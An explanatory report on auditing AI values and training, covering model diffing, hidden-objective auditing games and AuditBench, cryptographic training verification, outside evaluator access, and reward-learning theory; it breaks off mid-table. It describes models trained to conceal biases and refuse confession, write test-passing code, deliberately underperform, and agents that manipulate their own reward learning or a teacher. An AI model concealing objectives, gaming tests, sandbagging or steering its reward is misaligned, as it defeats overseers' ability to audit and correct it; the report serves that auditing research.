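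For a policy trained with DPO, subtracting the reference model's logits ranks the next tokens by how much each would add to the implicit reward. Christian and colleagues had to weight their differences to suppress junk tokens that neither model would write. Diff Mining leaves rare tokens in and relies on counting over many texts to filter out the noise. The method can't be applied directly to a reward model that outputs a single score, because that model no longer has logits. For the policy, the auditor needs full logits from both models, but not their weights. The two models must share a tokeniser (the rule for splitting text into tokens).

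In one test, Kocher and colleagues used a model that had learned to prefer cats although its fine-tuning data contained only number sequences. The method returned "cats", "kitten" and "furry". An auditor reading the data would have seen only numbers, so diffing can reveal learned content that a review of the data would miss.

A harder test used a model with 52 implanted biases, described in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (2025). Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues had trained Llama 3.3 70B on made-up documents about odd preferences that reward models supposedly have, such as liking chocolate in every recipe. They then trained it to act on these preferences and to hide that it was doing so. In a single pass over ordinary web text, Diff Mining returned tokens related to at least a third of the biases. "Chocolate" was among the 100 most raised tokens at 12.5% of positions,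 compared with about 0.1% expected for a random token in a vocabulary of 100,000.

Finding a token related to a bias falls well short of identifying the bias. "Kotlin" was fifth on the list, and the corresponding bias is that reward models penalise nullable types (a way of allowing for missing values) in the programming language Kotlin. An auditor who saw the token would know to try some Kotlin questions, but not what to look for in the answers. The token list also contained "XYZ", "for" and several digits. Kocher and colleagues matched tokens to biases using the full list of biases, which a real auditor wouldn't have.

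The choice of text also affects what the method finds. Multilingual text produced colour words, which correspond to a bias about answers in Spanish, and maths problems produced "odds", which corresponds to a bias about how to write probabilities. An auditor who runs the method only on web text could miss a value that affects behaviour only in other settings.

### Why test models are too easy to read

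Researchers usually test these methods on models with a single narrow round of fine-tuning, because they need to know what the methods should find. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) showed in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* that this makes the task unrealistically easy. They ran 33 such models and their originals on random web text and, for each pair, averaged the difference in activations on the first five tokens. This average often revealed the subject of the fine-tuning. When they added it to the model's activations, the model wrote text resembling its fine-tuning data, even in reply to unrelated requests.

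An agent built on GPT-5 then used the results to try to work out what each model had been trained for. It was more than twice as good at naming the broad purpose as agents that could only chat with the models, and over 30 times better at naming specific details.

The trace seems to be a form of overfitting. If every training example concerns cakes, a model can reduce its loss by favouring cake-related content whatever the input. Mixing unrelated text into the fine-tuning data mostly removed the trace. Developers train assistants on many subjects at once, so a method that works well on a model fine-tuned only on cakes may find much less in an assistant.

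Kocher and colleagues tested Diff Mining on fine-tuning data diluted with up to twice as much ordinary text. It found more relevant tokens than the activation method at every mixture. This is encouraging, but the comparison used one small family of cake-baking models, which are much narrower than an assistant. On a Llama model trained to imitate the reasoning of DeepSeek's R1, a broader kind of training, the top tokens included "Hmm", "Maybe" and "Perhaps". These reflect a style of reasoning and give little information about values.

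### Searching for a hidden objective

In 2025, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic tested whole audits in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained the original version of the 52-bias model and asked four teams of researchers, who didn't know its objective, to find out what was wrong with it. Three teams received the model's weights and samples of its training data, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive*, and those three found the hidden objective. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) notes that success relied heavily on the samples and that the team without them failed.

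The result supports giving auditors training data, but four teams are too few to separate how much the data helped from how much the weights helped. The training data also included documents that stated the biases outright, so auditors could find them by searching. There would be no such document for a value that a model learned gradually from thousands of ordinary comparisons.

Human teams can't replay a game once they know the answer, so later work has used AI agents as auditors. The main agent in Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* could chat with the target, search its training data and use interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal activity. It solved the same game in 13% of attempts, and often failed because it fixed on an early idea and stopped looking. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42%.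 Both the data search and the interpretability tools were important for solving the game. Anthropic had used this game while developing the agent, so these rates may somewhat overstate its ability.

A single game also can't show which tools work in general. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tests this on 56 models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or leaving loopholes when it writes reward functions. Half the models learned their behaviour from documents describing it and half from example conversations. All were then trained not to confess, half with a milder method and half with a stronger one. An agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run counted as a success if at least one was right.

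| Tool added to ordinary chat | How it works | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | The agent asks questions and sets the system prompt | 35.5% |
| Text completion with generated prompts | A helper model writes many fragments of plain text, and the target continues them | 58.0% |
| User sampling with generated prompts | The target writes the user's next message instead of its own | 53.2% |
| Prefilling with generated openings | A helper model writes the first words of the target's answers | 51.6% |
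| Summaries from Petri, another auditing agent | The agent reads about earlier test conversations with the target | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | The tool adds a direction associated with honest answers to the target's activations | 22.3% |

None of the three best tools looks inside the model. Much of their success came from models trained on documents. Text completion exposed these models especially well, probably because it resembles the format of their training. For models trained on conversations and given the stronger training against confession, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

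Tools that used the model's internals helped with the easiest targets, raising the agent's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On targets with the stronger training against confession, they lowered it by 3 to 4 points compared with chat alone. Honesty steering hurt because steered models often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agent spent its time on false leads. An auditor therefore shouldn't treat a confession obtained this way as evidence until another test supports it.

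In other runs, the agent got a relevant clue from the tools but failed to follow it up. One target wrote programs that gave the expected test answers without solving the problem. A sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into features people can try to label, detected features related to the input and output formats of programming contests. The agent then asked general questions about puzzles and coding but never tested for the cheating. A more capable agent might have learned more from the same clue, so these figures may partly reflect the agent's ability.

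Other evidence also suggests that internal access adds less than one might expect. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested how well agents could predict the effect of prompt changes on a model's behaviour. Agents with tools for reading activations did no better than those that only read the transcript.

All 56 models in AuditBench have something to find, so the success rates don't measure how often an agent would accuse a harmless model. Two smaller studies included harmless models. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a person working with an auditing agent identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither of the two benign models. The saboteurs had not been trained to conceal their behavior. Kocher and colleagues describe a game in which an auditing team had to distinguish two models that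 deliberately did badly on certain tasks from three normal ones. The team classified only one of the five correctly.

### Why a sound reward model does not certify the policy

Even if an auditor examines a reward model thoroughly and finds nothing wrong, the policy trained on its scores may have learned something other than what the reward model rewards. This can happen because training uses only the scores of the policy's answers to the training prompts. AI safety researchers call this the inner alignment problem.

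Suppose a reward model correctly favours telling people with worrying symptoms to see a doctor, and every such prompt in training contains the word "symptom". One policy could learn to send people to a doctor when they may be seriously ill, and another could learn to do so whenever the prompt contains that word. If the two give the same answers with the same probabilities on every training prompt, they get the same expected reward and the same penalty for moving away from the reference model, so PPO's objective doesn't distinguish between them. Their answers differ when a user describes crushing chest pain without using the word.

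The open copy of the Anthropic model gives some evidence that this kind of gap can arise. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues scored the model's answers by how many of the biases they followed, but held out five biases and removed every training example in which one of these applied. After DPO training on the scored answers, the model exploited the held-out biases more, as well as the others. The documents it had been trained on described reward models as favoring the held-out biases too, and it seems to have learned the general aim of getting high scores from reward models. An auditor who inspected only the scoring rule used in training would have found no reason for the model to follow those five.

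The result also depended on how the researchers used the scores. When they trained the model to imitate its high-scoring answers, it generalised worse to the held-out biases than the DPO version did, so two policies trained with the same scoring rule learned different things. The researchers had set out to produce a model with this objective, so the result doesn't show how often an ordinary training run would produce one.

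An auditor can look for such a gap by combining methods from this section and the last. Diff Mining compares the policy with its reference model and lists tokens that are more likely in the policy. If "chocolate" is on the list, the auditor can write pairs of recipes that differ only in whether they include chocolate, then compare their reward model scores. If the reward model scores both versions about equally, the policy's tendency to mention chocolate probably came from something other than the reward, such as an earlier stage of training or the policy's own generalisation. This works only for differences that show up in the diff.

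### Whether values have weights of their own

The containment claim would be much easier to check if an auditor could identify the weights that encode the values, but no method described here can do that.

An auditor who wanted to declare which part of a reward model holds its values would have to include the layers beneath the last one, even though the last layer looks like the best candidate because it produces the score and contains only a few thousand weights. Those weights have no meaning apart from the features they multiply. If someone rotated the lists of features and weights in the same way, every number in both could change while every score stayed the same. The same last layer on top of a different network would also encode different values.

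Developers can at least keep the changes from each stage of training apart. The researchers behind AuditBench taught the hidden behaviour with one set of added weights, froze that set, and trained a second set to prevent confessions. The finished weights are a sum,

W = W₀ + ΔW₁ + ΔW₂

where W₀ is the original model and each ΔW comes from one stage. An auditor who has the three parts can remove ΔW₂ and question the model as it was before it learned to conceal. But the split is by date, not by function. ΔW₁ also contains everything else the model learned at that stage, including the style of its training examples, and any values from pretraining are still in W₀.

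Features inside the network also don't divide cleanly into those that training created and those that were already there. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder trained only on the original Llama to find a feature that was active when their model added pointless decimals, recommended films or urged people to vote, all of which were implanted biases. The feature seems to be a single mechanism behind many behaviours. In the original model, though, it responds mainly to chemistry and other technical text, so switching it off might impair the model's chemistry as well as reduce its bias. A small follow-up study on LessWrong, *43 SAE features differentiate concealment from confession*, compared the trained model with its base. Some of the features associated with concealment appeared only after training, while others were ordinary patterns of language that training had strengthened.

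## Checking how the learned content was produced, and with what access

Examining a finished model can show what it has learned, but usually not which data it learned from. The origin claim is that the learned content came from the declared data by the declared procedure. To check this, an auditor needs records of the training run and a way to tell whether they are genuine.

### Committing to the data and the code

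A developer can make records harder to falsify by publishing a cryptographic hash of each one before training starts. A hash function turns a file into a short string. Changing one character of the file produces a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same string. If a developer publishes the hash of its labelling instructions in January and hands over the instructions in June, the auditor can recompute the hash to check whether anyone edited them in between.

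The developer of a reward model would commit in this way to the instructions, the comparisons, the training code and settings, and the starting weights. A Merkle tree lets one hash stand for a whole data set. The developer hashes each comparison, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until one hash is left. The developer can later show the auditor a single comparison and prove that it belonged to the set by supplying a few other hashes (17 for a set of 100,000), without revealing the rest of the data.

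The hashes don't show that the developer trained on the files, or that the files were genuine to begin with. A developer could change some of the labellers' choices and then hash the altered file, and the methods below wouldn't detect this because they start from the committed file. An auditor who worries about this needs evidence from outside the developer, for example from a labelling company that signs each choice as it comes in.

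### Re-running stretches of training

The most direct way to check a training run is to repeat it, but that costs as much as the original run. As Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) point out in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, a government that did this routinely would have to spend as much on computing as every AI developer combined.

In *Proof-of-Learning*, Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021) proposed repeating only samples of the training run. The developer saves a checkpoint every k steps and records the settings, which examples each step used, and a hash of those examples. The verifier picks a stretch between two checkpoints, loads the first, and repeats the k steps on the recorded examples. The stretch passes if the resulting weights are within a set distance of the second checkpoint. Jia and colleagues recommend checking the stretches with the largest weight changes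 in each pass through the data, because honest updates tend to be small and a faked record is likely to contain a jump.

The verifier also has to check the starting weights. If the developer says they were random, a statistical test can compare them with the distribution the developer named. If they came from an earlier model, the verifier needs a proof of how that model was trained, and so on back to random weights. The InstructGPT reward model would need proofs for pretraining, fine-tuning and reward training. A verifier who checked only reward training would miss any value leanings inherited from the base model.

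### Why re-runs rarely match exactly

Computers round the results of their sums, so the order of addition can change the total. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits. Adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which it rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 leaves it at 100. If the machine adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 100.8, which rounds to 101. Graphics processors (GPUs) split long sums among thousands of parallel lanes, and different types of GPU combine the parts in different orders. The resulting differences grow over many training steps.

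Jia and colleagues measured how far a repeated training run drifts from the original, using a small image classifier. When they repeated an entire run with the same starting weights and data order, the final weights differed from the originals by about 95% of the distance between independently trained models. When they repeated single steps, the error was about 0.1% of that distance. Newer schemes such as *SciCheck* (2026) therefore also recompute only short stretches of training from a committed starting point.

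But a tolerance gives a dishonest developer some room to cheat, because many small deviations can each stay within it and still add up. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists making proof-of-learning robust against cheating and scaling it to large models as unsolved problems.

Making training exactly repeatable would remove the need for a tolerance. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) had the trainer compute at higher precision than necessary and share some of its rounding decisions with the auditor. They matched runs exactly across three types of NVIDIA GPU, for models of up to 117 million parameters.

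The company Gensyn went further with a language model of 1.61 billion parameters, described in *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026). Its software adds numbers in the same order on every machine, and the order of the training data doesn't depend on how many GPUs are running. This lets anyone replay any pretraining step on ordinary hardware and compare the result bit for bit. No single machine could replay the whole run, so the plan is for many volunteers to check different steps. Training was about five times slower than with optimised standard software, and auditors have to trust Gensyn's proprietary library.

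Exact replay takes much less computation if the auditor uses the same type of GPU and the same software as the developer. *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reproduced all 2,100 steps tested on models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Exact repeatability and record-keeping lengthened training by 13% to 50% for the 7-billion-parameter model, with the largest increase on long texts. These tests used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which requires much less computation than pretraining.

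### Choosing which steps to check

A developer who can predict which steps the auditor will check can cheat in the others. In ReplayAudit the developer therefore seals all the records first, and only then does the auditor draw a random sample. If k of N steps are false and the auditor samples s of them, then

P(at least one false step in the sample) = 1 − C(N − k, s) / C(N, s)

where C(n, s) is the number of ways to choose s items from n. With 10 samples from 200 steps, the probability is 5% for one false step and about 23% for five. Raising the second figure to 90% takes 74 samples. The real odds are somewhat better, because the auditor has to start from the last checkpoint before each sampled step and so also replays some steps outside the sample.

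Xia and colleagues tried to save work by sampling mainly steps where the reported loss or weight change looked unusual. When the cheater quadrupled the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, 19 samples gave a 90% chance of picking a false step. When the cheater skipped updates, most of the unusual-looking steps were honest, and in two of three runs the method needed 92 samples, more than random choice. The researchers calculated these numbers knowing which steps were false, so a real auditor couldn't use them to decide how many samples to take.

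A developer who wanted to change a reward model's values might not need either kind of cheating. Putting some altered comparisons into one batch would affect a single training step, and a random sample of ten steps would include that step only 5% of the time. Checking is also slow. In a trial on a 7-billion-parameter model, the random audit took about 145 seconds to find a false report and stop, compared with 363 seconds for the whole training run.

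### Looking for undeclared data

Proof-of-learning protects against people who want credit for training they didn't do, so its security argument covers only cheats that take less computing than honest training. A developer with something to hide may be willing to use more. Choi and colleagues therefore set a harder problem, in which the developer trained on one data set, claims to have used another, and can use any feasible amount of computing.

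One part of the protocol prevents the developer from choosing convenient starting weights. Otherwise, a developer could claim that the random starting weights happened to equal the finished model. The developer hashes all the training examples together with a short random number and uses the result as the seed for both the starting weights and the data order. If the developer later swaps one example for a more innocuous one, the seed changes and the claimed order no longer fits the saved checkpoints. The developer also can't design examples to push the weights in a chosen direction, because the weights at each step aren't known when the examples are chosen.

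To check the fit cheaply, Choi and colleagues use the fact that a model briefly remembers what it has just seen. For an example d and a checkpoint W they compute

memorisation = average loss on held-out examples − loss on d

Suppose the held-out loss stays at 3.0, while the loss on a certain text falls from 3.0 at one checkpoint to 2.8 at the next. Memorisation has risen from 0 to 0.2, which suggests that the model trained on the text in between. In the experiments, memorisation of a stretch of data was highest on average at the checkpoint right after it. The effect was clearer in larger models, up to the largest tested, which had 1 billion parameters. Sampling 1% of the examples was enough, so the tests used only 1.3% of the original training computation. They detected records that joined two separate runs and records with invented checkpoints in the middle.

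Memorisation tests can't detect undeclared data directly, because the auditor doesn't have the hidden examples to test. When Choi and colleagues secretly added 5% computer code to one stretch of training, the memorisation test didn't detect it. However, the weights had moved further than usual, and retraining the stretch confirmed the mismatch. A modest addition in only a few stretches would escape detection. This is a serious gap for an auditor of values because a few data points can be enough to implant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a trigger sets off, as Donaghy and colleagues note.

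The protocol suits a reward model trained on a fixed set of comparisons better than a policy trained with PPO. The policy generates its own answers during training, so the developer cannot use a seed to commit to them beforehand, and Choi and colleagues exclude reinforcement learning for this reason. An auditor could still replay part of a PPO run if the developer had saved the answers, the random seeds and the exact reward model. The main experiments on replay and memorisation used image classification, pretraining and ordinary instruction tuning, so the preference stage remains untested.

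### Proofs and attested hardware

To re-run training, an auditor needs data and weights that the developer may want to keep secret. A zero-knowledge proof avoids this disclosure. It is mathematical evidence that a computation was correct, which the auditor can verify without seeing the private inputs or repeating the computation.

Producing such a proof is slow. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, cite a system named Kaizen that needs about 15 minutes to prove one training step of VGG-11, an older image classifier. At that rate, a thousand steps would take more than ten days. They consider proving every step of a large language model's training this way impractical with current techniques.

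Papers on LoRA fine-tuning, which trains fewer weights, make more ambitious claims. *VeriLoRA* (2025) describes proofs that cover the whole fine-tuning computation for models with about a billion parameters or more. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes a proof that fails if the developer swaps in a forbidden example, skips or reorders updates, or changes the settings. The proof keeps the training examples hidden.

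Liang and colleagues instead prove how a finished model performs on a test. The developer commits to the weights before the auditor picks the test texts, then proves what result the committed model gets on them. Proving the main operations of a 13-billion-parameter model took 131 seconds, measured part by part. In principle, an auditor could use the same procedure to test a reward model on fresh comparisons without seeing its weights. This would stop the developer from substituting another model or adjusting the real one to the test, but it would not show where the weights came from.

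Attested hardware relies on trust in a chip instead of on mathematics. A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a processor that even the machine's operator can't read or alter. When the environment starts, the chip signs a hash of the software loaded into it, and an auditor can trace the signature back to the manufacturer. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes extending this to training by having a key inside the environment sign all data and code that the developer loads later. An auditor with the complete logs could then check that the declared comparisons were used in the training run.

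*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports a slowdown of under 7% for an 8-billion-parameter model and almost none for a 70-billion-parameter model, but these figures are for answering queries, and training moves much more data between chips. Sources differ on whether the technology works across several GPUs. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), from April, reports that it does not yet, which would rule out frontier training runs on hundreds or thousands of chips. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), from August, describes encrypted links between the GPUs of a single system. The newer hardware probably explains the difference, but attesting a run across a whole data centre requires much more than protecting one system.

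For older GPUs without such protection, *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) proposes a compromise in which a protected CPU holds the model and the random seeds, sends the heavy calculations to the GPUs, and recomputes a random sample of them.

Physical security is also a concern, because a developer may have the chips in its own building. In 2025, NVIDIA did not claim that its version could resist sophisticated physical tampering.

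| Method | What an auditor can check | Largest model reached | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof-of-learning (Jia and colleagues) | Sampled stretches, within a tolerance | ResNet-50, an image classifier | Checkpoint storage and the re-runs |
| Training-data tests (Choi and colleagues) | Whether checkpoints fit the declared data and order | 1 billion parameters | 1.3% of training computation, plus re-runs |
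| Exact replay on varied hardware (Donaghy and colleagues) | Any pretraining step | 1.61 billion parameters | Training about 5 times slower |
| Exact replay on matching hardware (Xia and colleagues) | Sampled stretches of LoRA fine-tuning | 14 billion parameters | Training 13% to 50% longer at 7 billion parameters, plus re-runs |
| Proof of each training step (Kaizen) | The computation in every step | VGG-11, an image classifier | About 15 minutes per step |
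| Proof of a test result (Liang and colleagues) | The committed model's result on the auditor's texts | 13 billion parameters | 131 seconds for the main operations |
| Attested hardware | Which software and data the developer loaded | 70 billion parameters, answering queries only | Under 7% at 8 billion parameters |

### What a verified origin leaves open

Even if an auditor has verified every step of a run, the declared code may still do something its developers didn't intend. For example, graders at OpenAI accidentally had access to the policy's chains of thought. An exact replay would have reproduced the accident and passed the audit. To notice such a departure from the written description, someone has to read the code or search the stored records.

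The data can also carry values that nobody can see in them. The cat-loving model from the previous section is an example of "subliminal learning", an effect that Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) summarises their method. The researchers prompt a "teacher" model to be obsessed with cats and have it continue number sequences such as 845, 778, 982. They then train a "student" model on these continuations, which never mention cats, and the student sometimes becomes fond of cats too. This happened reliably with OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and also with one of Alibaba's Qwen models.

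In such a case, the hashes would match and the replay would succeed, but neither would reveal the trait. Donaghy and colleagues overstate what a full audit can do when they write that it makes an auditor certain which biases may be present in a model. Their claim assumes that someone can recognise the bias in the data.

Cloud and colleagues did not see traits pass from teacher to student when the two came from different base models. So an auditor should ask which model wrote each part of the training text, and whether it shares a base with the model under audit. The fine-tuning method may matter as well. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to low-rank adaptation. Outsiders can't easily check this explanation for the GPT models, because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works. The experiments trained students to imitate a teacher's text, so they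 don't show whether a trait could pass into a reward model through people's choices between a model's answers.

Deliberate sabotage is even harder to detect, because cryptographers have proved, under standard assumptions, that a trainer can implant some kinds of behaviour that no efficient test will find. Replaying the training would help against a saboteur who departed from the declared procedure, but the audit by Xia and colleagues does not cover harmful data that the developer included in its commitment.

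### What auditors can see in practice

Casper and colleagues argue that auditors need more than black-box access, because access to the weights lets them run stronger attacks and fine-tune the model, and information about training lets them examine how the developer made it. The argument is simpler for claims about where learned content came from, because nearly all the checks above need data, code or checkpoints.

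*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* points out that black-box access works for any kind of model and avoids some of the risks of deeper access. Developers worry mainly about trade secrets. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, Anthropic and OpenAI feared that evaluators working inside the companies could take proprietary information to rivals. The measures under discussion included having employees watch the evaluators work and barring evaluators from working at two laboratories at once. Choi and colleagues suggest a technical remedy, in which the auditor receives only hashes, while the full data and weights stay on an isolated computer cluster that both sides trust.

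In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed outside evaluators in the company and said they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI made a similar commitment within days. Later that month, six technology companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. It includes a pledge to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026).

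Reuters' sources said that, as late as 5 October, both Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture, already a business partner, as its first embedded evaluator. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the laboratories they assess.

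The most extensive arrangement so far is with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported on 15 October that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. METR can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto findings, and METR may publicly question a redaction. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access, and those in the lowest of its three tiers need approval to publish.

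The reported terms don't mention reward models, preference data or training logs. METR's staff may well be able to read such records and ask employees about them, which could uncover an honest mistake like the exposed chains of thought. But METR can't replay a stretch of training under these terms, because that requires the model's architecture. Attested hardware might solve this, because it can show an auditor that a declared program ran while keeping the model's design hidden.

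Access at OpenAI was less settled in October, when the company said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). It had also dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. If staff are afraid to talk to evaluators, interviews will be a poor substitute for records.

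The law gives regulators firmer rights than these voluntary agreements do. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can evaluate general-purpose models and request access through an interface or other technical means, including source code. Developers must also document their training methods, where their data came from and what they designed the model to optimise for. These provisions are broad enough to cover preference data and reward-model code, though the Act doesn't single out either. In Illinois, an audit duty begins in 2028. Its usefulness for checking claims about the origin of learned content will depend on whether auditors can demand training records as well as descriptions of safety procedures.

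These rights don't let an auditor recover records that the developer never kept. The developer has to publish the hashes before training and save the checkpoints, data order and random seeds during it. An auditor who arrives in 2028 will be able to replay an earlier run only if the developer kept these records.

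## When the learner can influence which reward function it learns

Complete training records show an auditor what feedback a system received, but not whether the system had an incentive to influence that feedback, which matters for the independence claim. The InstructGPT policy couldn't change its reward model during PPO because the reward model was frozen by then. The problem arises when a system keeps learning its reward function while acting on what it has learned so far.

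Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, worked out when such a system can steer its own learning toward a reward function that is easier to satisfy. In their main example, a child asks either its mother or its father whether to become a banker or a doctor, and adopts the answer. Becoming a banker is easier, so the child gets a reward of 10 under the banker reward function R_B and 1 under the doctor reward function R_D, whichever parent it asks. If the child already knows what each parent will say, choosing whom to ask amounts to choosing the career.

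### Two conditions on a learning process

A history is the sequence of everything the agent has done and observed, and a complete history is one that runs to the end of the task. The example has four complete histories, because the child can ask either parent and hear either answer. Armstrong and colleagues define a reward-learning process ρ as a probability for each reward function R, given a complete history h:

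P(R | h, ρ)

In the example, this probability is 1 for R_B if the parent said "banker" and 0 if the parent said "doctor". The definition is deliberately broad. *Learning and manipulating learning*, a plain-language account of the paper, notes that it even covers an agent that writes a goal on the ground and then takes the writing as its instructions. Most people wouldn't call that learning, so the paper adds two conditions that a process may or may not meet.

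Both conditions refer to the learner's beliefs about its environment. An environment μ determines what the learner will observe after each action. Here there are four environments, one for each pair of answers the parents might give. The learner starts with a prior ξ, which gives each environment a probability, and updates it by Bayes' rule.

A process is uninfluenceable if some rule η assigns reward functions to environments such that

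P(R | h, ρ) = Σ_μ P(R | η, μ) · P(μ | h, ξ)

for every complete history and every reward function. The facts of the environment then settle which reward is right, or at least how probable each one is. The learner's actions can reveal those facts but can't change them.

The other condition uses the average of the reward functions that a history leaves in play, weighted by their probabilities:

e(h) = Σ_R P(R | h, ρ) · R

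If R_B and R_D are equally probable, e(h) is a reward function that pays halfway between them. A process is unriggable if, from every partial history h_m,

Σ_h P(h | h_m, π, ξ) · e(h)

comes out the same for every policy π. The learner may still choose how much to find out. By looking at a coin that someone has tossed, it becomes certain of the result, and by looking away it stays at 50–50, but its average expectation is the same in both cases. If it could set the coin to heads or tails itself, its choice would shift that expectation and the process would be riggable.

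In an unriggable process, the expected reward function is a martingale, which means its expected value after the next step always equals its current value. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, because an average over facts the learner can't change doesn't depend on what the learner does.

### One rule under three sets of beliefs

The child's rule, "adopt the answer you are given", meets both conditions, only one, or neither, depending on what the child believes about the parents.

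| What the child believes beforehand | Chance of "banker" from the mother | Chance of "banker" from the father | Verdict on the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, and either answer is equally likely | 1/2 | 1/2 | Uninfluenceable |
| All four pairs of answers are equally likely | 1/2 | 1/2 | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | 1 | 0 | Riggable |

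If the parents agree, their shared opinion is a fact about the world, and asking either of them reveals it. The rule η assigns R_B to the environment where both say "banker" and R_D to the one where both say "doctor".

If all four pairs are equally likely, no such η exists. Suppose the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor". A child who asks the mother and hears "banker" adopts R_B with certainty, without knowing whether the father agrees. For that certainty to follow from facts, η must assign R_B to both environments that remain possible, including this one. But a child who asks the father and hears "doctor" adopts R_D with certainty, so by the same reasoning η must assign R_D to this environment, which contradicts its assignment of R_B.

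The process is still unriggable, because neither parent is more likely than the other to say "banker". In general, asking the mother instead of the father changes the chance of "banker" by

P(mother "banker", father "doctor") − P(mother "doctor", father "banker")

If the probabilities are 0.3 and 0.1, for example, the child can raise the chance of becoming a banker by 0.2. The follow-up post *why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable* explains that the process is unriggable when these two probabilities are equal, and uninfluenceable only when both are 0.

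Ryan Carey, commenting on Armstrong's *Comparing reward learning/reward tampering formalisms* (2020), suggests an analogy with medical trials. An uninfluenceable learning process is like a treatment that has no effect on any patient, while an unriggable one is like a treatment whose effects average out to zero. When the parents disagree, the child's choice of parent decides the career, but the effects cancel across the two kinds of disagreement.

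### What unriggable learning still allows

A learner can do a lot of damage without changing the average of the reward functions it might learn. Suppose a coin toss decides which side an agent plays in a game of chess. If it lands heads, the agent plays white and gets a reward of 1 if white wins, and if it lands tails, the agent plays black and gets the opposite reward. Before the toss, the agent can press a button that swaps the two reward functions without changing which side it plays.

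Whether or not the agent presses the button, the chance of being rewarded for a white win is one half, so the process is unriggable. But once the agent has pressed the button, it gets its reward by losing. If it would win one game in ten against a strong opponent but can lose almost every game on purpose, pressing the button raises its expected reward from 0.1 to nearly 1.

Armstrong and colleagues also proved a partial converse. For any unriggable process, there is an uninfluenceable one, possibly over a larger set of environments, in which the learner sees the same observations with the same probabilities and has the same expected reward function after every history. The follow-up post illustrates this with a ghost that has its own opinion about the child's career and possesses whichever parent the child asks. The child can't tell this situation from the one with four equally likely pairs,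 but the ghost's opinion is now a single fact that asking either parent reveals.

The theorem offers limited reassurance because the equivalent uninfluenceable process can include environments that nobody thinks are possible. In one variant, both parents write down their answers, and the child chooses whose answer counts and then sees both. The equivalent process needs sixteen environments, and in twelve of them the child's choice changes what the parents have already written. Including those twelve produces the correct probabilities.

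The equivalence also doesn't remove the chess problem. If the colour that has to win were settled in advance and the button changed which side the agent plays, the agent would see the same things with the same probabilities. It would be learning a real fact about which colour has to win, but it would still press the button and lose on purpose. A developer who has shown that a process is unriggable therefore can't cite the theorem as evidence that it is safe.

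Uninfluenceable learning can also teach the wrong thing. The earlier post *reward function learning the learning process* notes that a reward that never changes is uninfluenceable, and so is "find out what the adult wants and do the opposite". A reader's comment on *Learning and manipulating learning* describes a more troubling case, in which an agent has a permanent reward for its teacher's smiles. The agent can't influence which reward function it has, but it has a strong incentive to give the teacher drugs that cause smiling. An auditor could confirm that the agent can't influence its reward function and still miss that it would manipulate the teacher.

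### Giving up reward to steer the lesson

A learner that maximises the reward it expects to end up with picks the policy π with the highest

V(π) = Σ_h P(h | π, ξ) · Σ_R P(R | h, ρ) · R(h)

This has the same form as Dewey's formula for an agent with a pool of utility functions. An agent can raise V either by doing well under the reward functions it has or by steering towards histories that make an easy reward function more probable.

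In the example where the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", suppose the learner now loses 1 point for asking the mother, whichever reward function turns out to apply.

| Choice | Score under R_B | Score under R_D | Reward function the child adopts | Score the child counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the mother | 9 | 0 | R_B | 9 |
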